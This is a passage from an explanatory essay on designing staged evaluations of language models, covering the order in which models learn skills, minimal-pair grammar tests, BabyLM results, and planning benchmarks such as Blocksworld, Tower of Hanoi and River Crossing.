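Billa also measured how many independent directions a network's internal activity used on each task. This number fell sharply early in training and then recovered. For the hard tasks, the low point always came before the network learned them. Billa couldn't use it to predict which hard task the network would learn first, so it isn't a substitute for running the tests.

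Models can also lose skills. On a logic task about putting objects in order, the Pythia model with 410 million weights reached 28% after 100,000 steps and later fell to 4%. An emergence point marks only the first success, so it's worth plotting the whole curve.

### What if a model learns logic first?

A direct way to test whether the order is fixed is to change what a model learns first. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights to predict the next step of a proof, using about 2.6 billion tokens of formal logic. They then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and compared it with a model that had seen only the text. They tested both models on 17 tasks from the collection that Liu and colleagues built.

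The logic-trained model needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the plain model to reach an average accuracy of 80%. It finished at 87%, compared with 77% for the plain model, whose accuracy had evidently dropped after reaching 80%.

The order changed much less than the speed. Across the 14 tasks compared, the two models' orders correlated at 0.80. Cheng and colleagues also trained one model first on sorting and other simple procedures, and another first on sequences of matching brackets. The correlations among the four models' orders ranged from 0.56 to 0.90.

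The 0.56 for logic against brackets is weak evidence that early training can rearrange the order, because figures based on so few tasks are very imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.80, for example, runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Cheng and colleagues also ran each kind of training only once to the full 100 billion tokens, so nobody knows how closely two plain models with different starting values would have agreed.

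### Which order should a test follow?

"Addition comes before multiplication" can mean that models learn addition earlier (order of learning), that they need addition in order to multiply (logical prerequisite), or that fully trained models make fewer mistakes on addition (order of difficulty). Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, a model will probably learn the capital of France before the capital of Bhutan and make fewer mistakes on it, but it doesn't need one fact to learn the other.

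The order of learning is useful for following a training run. A designer can take it from earlier runs of similar models, counting a stage as reached when the score passes a fixed threshold well above chance. If a new run reaches the stages in a different order, that is a reason to check the data and the test, though there may be nothing wrong. Because skills grow in parallel, the tester should run the later stages from the start. A score that counts only perfect answers can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump.

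Comparisons of finished models depend on the order of difficulty, which can resemble the order for people. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that sentence types had almost the same order of difficulty for OpenAI's o4-mini as for people, with a correlation of 0.93. One pair of misleading sentence types was in the opposite order for models. Human-like differences in difficulty also tended to disappear when models were too weak or too strong for the sentences, which is another example of floor and ceiling effects.

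Showing that one skill is a prerequisite for another requires an experiment. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats skill A as a prerequisite for skill B if training on A reduces the amount of data a model needs to learn B. By that standard, their own results and those of Evanson and colleagues show only which skill came first. Without such an experiment, a developer whose model fails stage four shouldn't assume that more training on stage three will fix the failure.

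All of the evidence on the order of learning comes from models with at most 13 billion weights, and most of the tasks would be trivial for a current chatbot. The models had only been pretrained, so the results don't cover post-training, in which developers now teach models to reason at length and use tools. Developers rarely publish checkpoints of the leading models, so outside researchers can't repeat the studies on them. A test of small base models can reasonably put copying and simple word forms in an early stage and multi-step arithmetic in a late one. The order of learning is unknown for the abilities in a test that runs from, say, writing a short program to planning a week of research.

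## How can language ability be tested in stages?

Language is a natural subject for a staged evaluation of small base models, because even early checkpoints have usually learned something about it. A workable sequence goes from word knowledge through grammar and sentence meaning to connected text. In this invented example, every item consists of a correct text and an incorrect one that differ in a single word:

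| Step | Correct version | Incorrect version |
|---|---|---|
| Word knowledge | To speak very quietly is to whisper. | To speak very quietly is to shout. |
| Grammar | She sells these old books. | She sells this old books. |
| Sentence meaning | Ann sold her car to Ben, so the car now belongs to Ben. | Ann sold her car to Ben, so the car now belongs to Ann. |
| Connected text | Tom put a key in the box. Later he moved it to the drawer and put a coin in the box. The drawer now contains the key. | The same story, ending "The drawer now contains the coin." |

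The grammar item requires knowing how words fit together, the car item requires working out who did what to whom, and the story requires keeping track of objects across sentences. These steps are not strict prerequisites for each other, so the designer has to check the order against results.

In half of the sentence-meaning items, the correct answer should be the person mentioned first, as in "Ann bought a car from Ben, so the car now belongs to Ann". Otherwise, a model could pass by always choosing the name mentioned last.

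### Minimal pairs

Linguists call two sentences that differ in one grammatical point a minimal pair. A model passes the item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. These are invented figures for the grammar item, leaving out "She sells", which is the same in both sentences:

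| Sentence | "these" or "this" | "old" | "books" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sells these old books | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| She sells this old books | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.00000003 |

After "She sells", the word "this" is three times as likely as "these". But "books" is a hundred times less likely after "this old" than after "these old", so the correct sentence, "She sells these old books", is about 33 times as probable overall as "She sells this old books".

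BLiMP, the best-known collection of minimal pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers 12 areas of English grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the human score at roughly 90% for individuals and 96% for the combined judgements of 20 people.

The method works on very weak models because they don't have to understand a question or write an answer. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so every checkpoint can supply the probabilities. A model that has learned nothing scores about 50%, so even early progress shows up as a score above that.

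Instructions are much less suitable at this level. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. The organisers considered replacing some of their tests with prompts, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a task from a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism for learning from a prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

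The comparison has to be within a pair because probability depends on meaning as well as grammar. A model might well give "The dogs is hungry" a higher probability than "The dentist juggled eleven turnips", which is grammatical but describes an unlikely event. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) examined 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not paired. A fixed probability therefore could not serve as a pass mark. Longer sentences also tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra word multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below 1. The two sentences should have the same length, or the tester should compare their average probability per word.

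A high score can still come from a shortcut, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their leading models.

Minimal pairs can still separate current open models if the grammar is hard enough. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words like "ever", which fits in "Nobody has ever left" but not in "Somebody has ever left". In Czech, Google's Gemma 3 scored 69% with 1 billion weights and 95% with 27 billion. A small model trained on about a gigabyte of Czech text scored 86%, while the much larger Llama 3.1 8B scored 78%. Exposure to the language can therefore matter more than size. Some languages seem to have very few pairs. All the Chinese scores are multiples of one ninth, which suggests a single pair moves the score by 11 points.

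### When the answer format hides ability

A child may understand a word long before being able to say it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, investigated whether a demanding answer format similarly hides more ability in weak models than in strong ones. They gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, four tasks in two formats each:

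| Task | Less demanding format | More demanding format |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer |
| Solve trick questions | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one | Write the answer |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability directly | Ask which word comes next, then measure its probability |
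| Judge grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct, 1 or 2 |

The less demanding format generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This interaction between format and size was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions, though barely so for grammar (p = 0.046). Pythia and OLMo models of all sizes scored close to 50% when asked which sentence was more correct.

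A gap in percentage points would shrink anyway as both scores approached 100%, so Hu and Frank used log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), for the tasks with right and wrong answers. If a small model scores 80% in one format and 50% in the other, the gap in log odds is 1.39. If a large model scores 95% and 90%, the gap is 0.75, so the format still affects the small model more.

They also tested ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the digit-pattern and last-word tasks. The model showed ability earlier in training with the less demanding format, and its results with the more demanding format caught up later.

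Guessing may explain part of the gap on the digit patterns. A model that knows nothing will choose some right answers by luck but will hardly ever write one. The grammar task doesn't have this problem, because chance is 50% in both formats. Choosing isn't always easier than writing. Hu and Frank mention a study in which models did worse at choosing answers, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately misleading.

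For a staged evaluation, the main danger is a change of format between stages. Suppose two models get these invented scores:

| | Grammar, by probability | Sentence meaning, by probability | Sentence meaning, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 85% | 80% | 52% |
| Large model | 92% | 88% | 86% |

If the grammar stage uses probabilities and the meaning stage uses prompts, the larger model appears to be 34 points better at understanding sentence meaning. With probabilities in both stages, the difference is 8 points, so most of the apparent gain is in the ability to handle a prompt.

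The simplest solution is to keep one format throughout. BabyLM's organisers did this in 2025 for a test in which models must work out what is in a box after a series of moves. Models wrote the answer in the original version, but the organisers had them assign probabilities to five possible endings instead, as in their other tests. If later stages need written answers, the tester should also give the earlier items in that format, because a model that then fails items it passed before has a problem with the format.

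### Stages based on children's ages

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Babbling to Fluency*, sorted existing language tests into three stages based on research on children, and tested 15 models from 2019 to 2024:

| Stage | Age | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 6 | Fill in a missing word; reject sentences such as "This ice cream conceals Adam"; decide whether one sentence follows from another that contains "because", "if" or "why" |
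| 2 | 6 to 12 | Minimal pairs from many areas of grammar; judge single sentences; decide whether one sentence follows from another with more complex grammar |
| 3 | Over 12 | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences; answer logic questions about a short text |

The models that did well in stage three didn't always do well in the first two. Most models did at least as well in stage two as in stage one. T5 and RoBERTa, two older models, scored about half as high as the others on missing words, and the newer Gemma 2 lagged on the ice cream items. Stage three was harder. Accuracy on the logic questions ranged from 31% to 72%, compared with 25% for guessing.

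Yang and colleagues conclude that models do not follow the human path and that training data better explains the models' results. But the test itself probably caused some of the reversals. Versions of T5 trained to follow instructions scored 81% and 90% on the missing words after correction for guessing, and similar versions of Gemma 2 scored 85% and 87% on the ice cream items. Yang and colleagues also varied the format by task, using probabilities for missing words and minimal pairs, training the models further for several other tasks, and prompting chat versions for the logic questions.

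The division into stages is also doubtful. Two of the three tasks in stage one draw on the same two collections as two of the tasks in stage two. A sentence containing "because" can still be too hard for a five-year-old, so there was little reason to expect stage one to be much easier.

One of T5's mistakes shows a weakness of probability scoring. In "You don't have to ___! We're not late!", the model chose "wait" instead of "rush". "You don't have to wait" is a common phrase, but it doesn't fit the second sentence. Word items should therefore include wrong answers that form common phrases. Otherwise, a model can pass without using the context.

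### Stages based on theories of syntax

In *Acquisition in Babies and Machines*, Rossi, Formichi and colleagues (2025) took their stages from two theories of how children acquire sentence structure. According to the Growing Trees approach, children gain access to this structure in layers. Simple sentences come first, then questions such as "Who is watering the flowers?", and then "why" questions and embedded clauses. The Neo-Emergentist approach holds that children start with broad categories and refine them, which puts simple sentences and basic questions in the same early stage.

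Rossi and colleagues wrote 100 Italian sentences for each of 89 variants of 17 sentence types, or 8,900 in total. They then measured how improbable each sentence was for four models. These are the averages for the Growing Trees stages, with higher numbers for less probable sentences:

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeTS-3M, trained on 3 million tokens of speech to children | 33.8 | 61.6 | 65.1 |
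| ita-baseline-small | 37.3 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| GePpeTto, 117 million weights | 40.6 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| Minerva, 7 billion weights | 32.3 | 41.4 | 48.5 |

The numbers rise in the predicted order for every model, but sentences in later stages also tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. When Rossi and colleagues controlled for length, the three Growing Trees stages still helped predict the results, but the two Neo-Emergentist stages did not.

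Only NeTS-3M then showed significant differences between all three stages, and those differences do not support the predicted order. The adjusted difference was 6.7 between stages one and two, 2.8 between two and three, and 3.9 between one and three. Since 2.8 and 3.9 add up to 6.7, stage three must lie between the other two. For Minerva, the same reasoning puts stage one in the middle.

A more basic problem is that the test has no incorrect sentences. Relative clauses are rarer than simple statements, so even a model with perfect grammar should usually give them a lower probability. The sentence types could still make good stages if the test paired each correct sentence with an incorrect one.

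Rossi and colleagues also tracked NeTS-3M over ten passes through its training text. From the first pass to the last, the averages fell from 46.9 to 40.7 in stage one, from 73.0 to 61.1 in stage two and from 76.0 to 62.3 in stage three. Performance in the three stages improved together, much like the grammar skills in GPT-2.

### Comparing models with children directly

*DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) collects seven tasks with answers from children, adults or both. Because many of the tasks use pictures, the paper tests nine models that handle images as well as text.

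The scores measure how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not whether they are correct. Suppose 60% of four-year-olds pick the swordfish when they hear "swordfish", 30% pick another fish and 10% pick something else. A model matches them best if it assigns those same probabilities to the choices. For the first five tasks below, the score is the difference between the model's distribution and people's, so a lower score means a closer match. The last two scores measure how well the model and people agree about which things are similar, so for these, higher is closer.

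| Task | Participants | Untrained model | Closest trained model | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the named picture | 294 children, 18 to 30 months | 0.087 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Choose a picture for a word | 1,780 people, aged 3 to adult | 0.740 | 0.179 | 0.091 |
| Choose a picture for a sentence | 514 children, aged 11 to 12 | 0.908 | 0.576 | 0.028 |
| Match captions that differ in word order | 171 adults | 0.258 | 0.250 | Not available |
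| Name an associated word | Over 7,040 children and adults | 0.495 | 0.495 | Not available |
| Look at pairs of pictures | 73 infants, 4 to 14 months | 0.246 | 0.138 | 0.251 |
| Find the odd one out | 12,340 adults | 0.054 | 0.397 | Not available |

Some of these tasks are much more useful than others. Training made a large difference to performance on the vocabulary task, but almost none on captions or word association. On the infants' picture pairs, the untrained model was closer to the infants than any trained model was.

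The vocabulary task came closest to a developmental scale. Weaker models resembled younger children more, while stronger models resembled older children and adults. Tan and colleagues found the same trend across 32 checkpoints of one model, OpenCLIP. The resemblance may partly reflect the number of mistakes, since young children make more mistakes and weak models spread their probability more widely. To show that a model develops like a child, a tester would also have to compare which wrong pictures the model and children choose when their overall accuracy is the same.

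### The BabyLM challenge

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the latest BabyLM competition, which has a new track combining English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants train a model on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, usually with no more than ten passes over the text. Bazin and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has heard about 50 million words.

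Entrants must submit a checkpoint after every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million and, in the larger tracks, every 100 million up to a billion. That makes 28 checkpoints, or 19 in the small track, most of which come early in training. To keep evaluation manageable in 2025, the organisers required only a fifth of the items at intermediate checkpoints.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which include BLiMP, the box task, and tests of everyday knowledge (EWoK) and properties of concepts (COMPS). Others compare models with people. One tracks how predictable each word becomes across checkpoints to estimate when the model learned it, then compares this with the age at which children learn the word.

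The 2025 checkpoints show why models should be tested during training as well as at the end. All the models' BLiMP scores rose with training. When the models formed the past tense of invented verbs, their agreement with people's choices didn't change for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. On the box task, scores in the 100-million-word track started high, fell and rose again, so a single early checkpoint could have misrepresented progress.

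The 2026 results give little sign that models learn words in the same order as children. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a significantly negative score of −11.58 for the official GPT-2 model in the 100-million-word track. It found no reliable relationship for its own 18-layer model, which the leaderboard counts as zero and therefore ranks above GPT-2 on this test. *URCHIN* (2026) describes a model that scores zero on the same test by design. That model still averaged 3.59 across the human-likeness tests, compared with −2.32 and −3.96 for two official models, partly because it predicted reading times better. A high average on these tests therefore can't show that a model develops like a child.

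Grammar scores are higher, but still below those of people. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) cites an early leaderboard from May 2026, where the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model reached 86% in an earlier edition with no limit on passes over the text, and that a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored only 65% on rarer constructions.

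The results in the 10-million-word track bear most directly on the four steps from words to connected text. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives these scores for the official GPT-2 model from July 2026:

| Test | Score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 65% | 50% |
| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | 51% | 50% |
| Properties of concepts (COMPS) | 52% | 50% |
| Tracking the contents of boxes | 19% | 20% |

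This fits a sequence that puts grammar before sentence meaning and connected text, at least for models this small. But scores on the last three tests are at the floor, so they can't show which of those abilities comes next. A designer who wants to measure such a model's further progress needs easier items, such as a story in which one object moves once.

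## How can reasoning and planning be tested in stages?

People have to write most language items one by one, but a computer can generate reasoning and planning problems. The designer writes a program with an adjustable setting, such as the number of deduction steps, and the program produces as many items as the test needs. These invented items show two such settings:

| Setting | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
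| Deduction steps | Every wug is a dax. Tom is a wug. Is Tom a dax? | Every wug is a dax. Every dax is a fep. No fep is a lorp. Tom is a wug. Is Tom a lorp? |
| Constraints | Seat Ann, Ben and Cal in a row, with Ann to the left of Ben. | Seat Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve in a row. Ann is next to Ben, Dee is to the left of Ann, Cal is not at an end, and Eve is not next to Cal. |

Made-up words such as "dax" keep a model from answering from general knowledge. The tester can also generate new items after a model has finished training, which makes contamination less likely.

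The generator has to check each puzzle, since random rules can leave no solution, or so many that a guess might work. For the grid puzzles in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), a program tries every valid path. It regenerates the puzzle with fewer rules if there is no solution, and with more rules if there are more than 50 solutions.

### One planning item at two levels

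Blocksworld is a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. A hand can hold one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table or on another block.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a large planning test built from Blocksworld and a delivery problem. In one Blocksworld item, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions: lift the yellow block, put it on the table, lift the orange block, and stack it on the red one.

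Adding a green block on yellow and a white block on red makes the item harder. Green, yellow, white and orange now all have to move, so the shortest plan has eight actions.

A program can mark any answer by executing it. The program keeps a record of where each block is, checks before every action that the rules allow it, and then updates the record. Here it checks a faulty plan for the harder item:

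| Step | Action | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift green | Hand empty, nothing on green | Hand holds green |
| 2 | Put green on the table | Hand holds green | Hand empty |
| 3 | Lift yellow | Hand empty, nothing on yellow | Hand holds yellow |
| 4 | Put yellow on the table | Hand holds yellow | Hand empty |
| 5 | Lift orange | Hand empty, nothing on orange | Hand holds orange |
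| 6 | Stack orange on red | White is on red | Illegal, so the plan fails |

If every action is legal, the program then checks whether orange is on red. It doesn't need a reference answer, so it accepts any plan that works. GPT-4's plan for the original item had six actions because it needlessly moved red from blue to the table, but PlanBench still counted it as a success.

A test of efficient planning also needs the length of the shortest plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, calculate it with a formula for items in which every goal block starts in a different tower:

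shortest plan = 2 × (blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

In the harder item, three blocks cover the two goal blocks, which gives 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8.

### When the setting is not the difficulty

A larger setting doesn't always make an item harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 and 10 need 1,023. But a simple rule gives every move. The solver moves the smallest disk on the first move and every other move after that, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the remaining moves, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

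River Crossing needs fewer moves but more search. Three actors and their three agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The solution takes 11 crossings, but the solver has to try different combinations of passengers, and some legal crossings don't bring it closer to the solution.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave both puzzles to models that reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of five-disk Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, typically making its first mistake around the fourth. Search may not fully explain the failure, because a puzzle this short has few possibilities to search. They suggest that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare on the web, so the models had seen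 few of them in training.

Even within River Crossing, a puzzle with more pairs can be easier. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. In the larger puzzle, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings, without separating any actor from their agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, pairs have to split up. Stages based on the number of pairs would put these two puzzles in the wrong order.

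Some designers measure difficulty by how much work a solver program has to do. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) rates rail puzzles by the number of positions a program examines before it finds a solution. This captures search better than counting moves does, but it may not match what models find hard. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, asked three models whether logical formulas could be satisfied. Some formulas led a solver into up to 51 times as many dead ends as others of similar size. Two models scored 20 and 17 percentage points higher on the formulas that were easy for the solver, but the third scored 32 points lower on them. This is only weak evidence against using solver effort, because accuracy was between 18% and 53% on a yes/no question, so the models may hardly have been solving the formulas.

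*ClassicLogic* (2026) instead sets the level of a logic puzzle by the solving techniques it requires. A solver limited to that level's techniques must be able to finish the puzzle.

These measures only predict the order of difficulty, so the designer still has to check that order against models' results. Changing one setting at a time helps to identify why a model fails. Bohnet and colleagues vary tower height and the number of goal blocks in separate sets of items, so they can tell which of the two causes a failure.

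Planning may also involve more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models, with up to 27 billion weights, on eight kinds of planning question. They fitted item response theory models with one to four abilities to the results, and two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. The first, working out which actions are possible and what they change, improved with model size and longer reasoning. The second, judging which situations are reachable and what has to happen on the way, barely improved. In their statistical model, the chances of success on the two parts multiply, so 90% on the first and 30% on the second give 27% overall. A single planning score would not show which ability limits a model.

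### How errors add up

Length still matters when every step is easy, because one mistake can ruin the whole plan. If a model gets each step right with probability p and the steps are independent, it gets two steps right with probability p × p and n steps right with probability pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
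| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Success rates of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same on a test of single steps, but the higher rate raises the task length that a model has an even chance of completing from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point, though it also finds that real models don't have a constant success rate per step and may correct their own mistakes.

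A small, constant error rate can look like a collapse as puzzles get longer. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% and 12 disks 2%.

### Are sudden jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported that some abilities were absent in small models and present in large ones, and couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring can create such jumps. An invented family of five models, tested on problems with 20 steps, shows how:

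| Model | Success per step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 60% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 1% |
| 4 | 90% | 12% |
| 5 (largest) | 99% | 82% |

The success rate per step rises steadily across the models. But if only a perfect answer gets credit, the first three models seem to have no ability and the fifth seems to gain it suddenly.

This doesn't explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found some abilities appear only once a model's prediction error in pretraining falls below a certain level, and that smoother scores don't remove this threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also describes training runs that differ only in their random starting values but split into two groups, which a smooth average would hide.

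*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the more practical objection that users often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program that is 95% correct may not run. It adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump, too late to use it as a warning.

A staged evaluation can avoid much of the problem by recording both the share of perfect plans, which shows whether a model is useful at that stage, and the position of the first error, which shows whether it is getting closer. The share of legal moves is a worse measure of progress, because a model can make legal moves forever without approaching the goal.

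### From PlanBench to "The Illusion of Thinking"

PlanBench launched with about 26,000 prompts across eight kinds of task, including writing a plan, predicting a plan's result and replanning after an unexpected change. GPT-4 did poorly on the Blocksworld problems, even though none had more than five blocks or needed more than 16 actions. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, did far better than earlier models but was still well short of solving the benchmark.

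*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers published in June 2025, argued that such models had a more basic limit. Shojaee and colleagues tested them on Hanoi, River Crossing, a form of Blocksworld and a puzzle about swapping checkers, and had a program execute the moves. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. For Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

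*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the test design. One objection was that the output limit was too small for the larger puzzles. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the moves for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13 (about 82,000). Models also sometimes stopped partway through a list of moves, writing that it was getting too long. In a small trial, Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and several models did very well using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

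The output limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the moves take only about 2,600 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also found that, in 10-disk puzzles, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so moves. Textbooks often use Hanoi to teach recursion, so a model may be able to write a program for it from memory without being able to carry out the moves itself.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit rule for each move and shuffled the disk labels so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed when the list of moves was long. So models seem to fail at Hanoi mainly because they carry out long procedures unreliably, which is a real weakness but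 is little evidence of whether they can find a plan.

Lawsen's second objection was that some River Crossing items had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross with a boat that holds three, but the original test counted every failure on these items against the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They replied that the main result still held, because most models had already failed at three pairs. That is a fair defence of the result for those models, but the unsolvable items had made the test seem to cover a much wider range of difficulty than it did.

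Lawsen also pointed out that the original Blocksworld prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the scoring program accepted any valid one. Finding a valid plan in Blocksworld is easy, while finding the shortest can be very hard, so a model that followed the instructions would have faced a harder problem than the scoring required.

A designer can prevent these faults by running a solver on every item, checking that the correct answer fits within the output limit, and scoring exactly what the prompt asks for. Unsolvable items can be useful if they are deliberate. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) creates them with small changes, such as removing the only truck in a package's destination city, so that the correct answer is that no plan exists.

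### Where planning performance stands

The problem sizes at which models fail have risen quickly. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench datasets without help from other programs, so PlanBench has little room left to measure improvement.

A much harder test comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, who later added 2026 models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models couldn't use tools. This table compares them with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of three conventional planning programs, which had 30 minutes per task. In the last column, random strings replace all the meaningful names:

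| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | With scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, more than a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain and 34 of 45 in Blocksworld, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where the planning program solved 31. The planning programs ran on a single processor and typically took seconds, while the language models needed far more computing power.

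Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest one is harder, and the evidence that models can do it is less clear. Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for Blocksworld items with over 100 goal blocks before it began to fail intermittently. They say its successful plans were as short as possible, but elsewhere in the paper they report a success rate of about 58% on these items, with a shortest plan for only 21%. If both figures are right, most of the valid plans were longer than necessary.

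Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested newer models on 4 × 4 sliding puzzles. Each model had to write all the moves in one answer, without tools:

| Model | Solved, shortest solution 10–40 moves | Solved, shortest solution 50–60 moves | Solved in the fewest moves, 10–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
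| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 64% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 12% | 1% |

The first three models are at the ceiling if the test only counts solved puzzles, but they still differ in efficiency and have room to improve. On the longest puzzles, Astra used an average of 71 more moves than necessary, which made its solutions more than twice as long as they had to be. Grading solutions on efficiency can therefore extend a scale without adding harder items.

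These puzzles are easier than sliding puzzles in general. To be sure of the length of the shortest solution, Cheng and Ling used only boards that can be solved with every move bringing a tile closer to its place. Many other boards require moving a tile away from its place first.

### Acting with tools and feedback

In all of these tests, the model writes a complete plan before any action is carried out. An agent, a model that can act and see the results, can correct a plan as it goes. Suppose an agent follows the faulty Blocksworld plan above. When it tries to stack orange on red, the program rejects the action because white is in the way. The agent puts orange down, moves white to the table, picks up orange again and stacks it. It reaches the goal in ten legal actions instead of eight, so it passes the item that the written plan failed.

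Feedback also changes how length affects success. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but always notices and can retry once, it fails a step only if both tries fail. If the tries are independent, its success rate rises from 99% to 99.99% per step, and from 37% to 99% over 100 steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split 20-disk Hanoi among many model calls instead of relying on one long answer, and completed over a million moves without an error.

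This only works for mistakes that the agent can notice and undo. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. An agent that sends the wrong email can't undo it either. A staged test of acting should therefore include some irreversible actions in its later stages, along with steps whose mistakes don't show up immediately.

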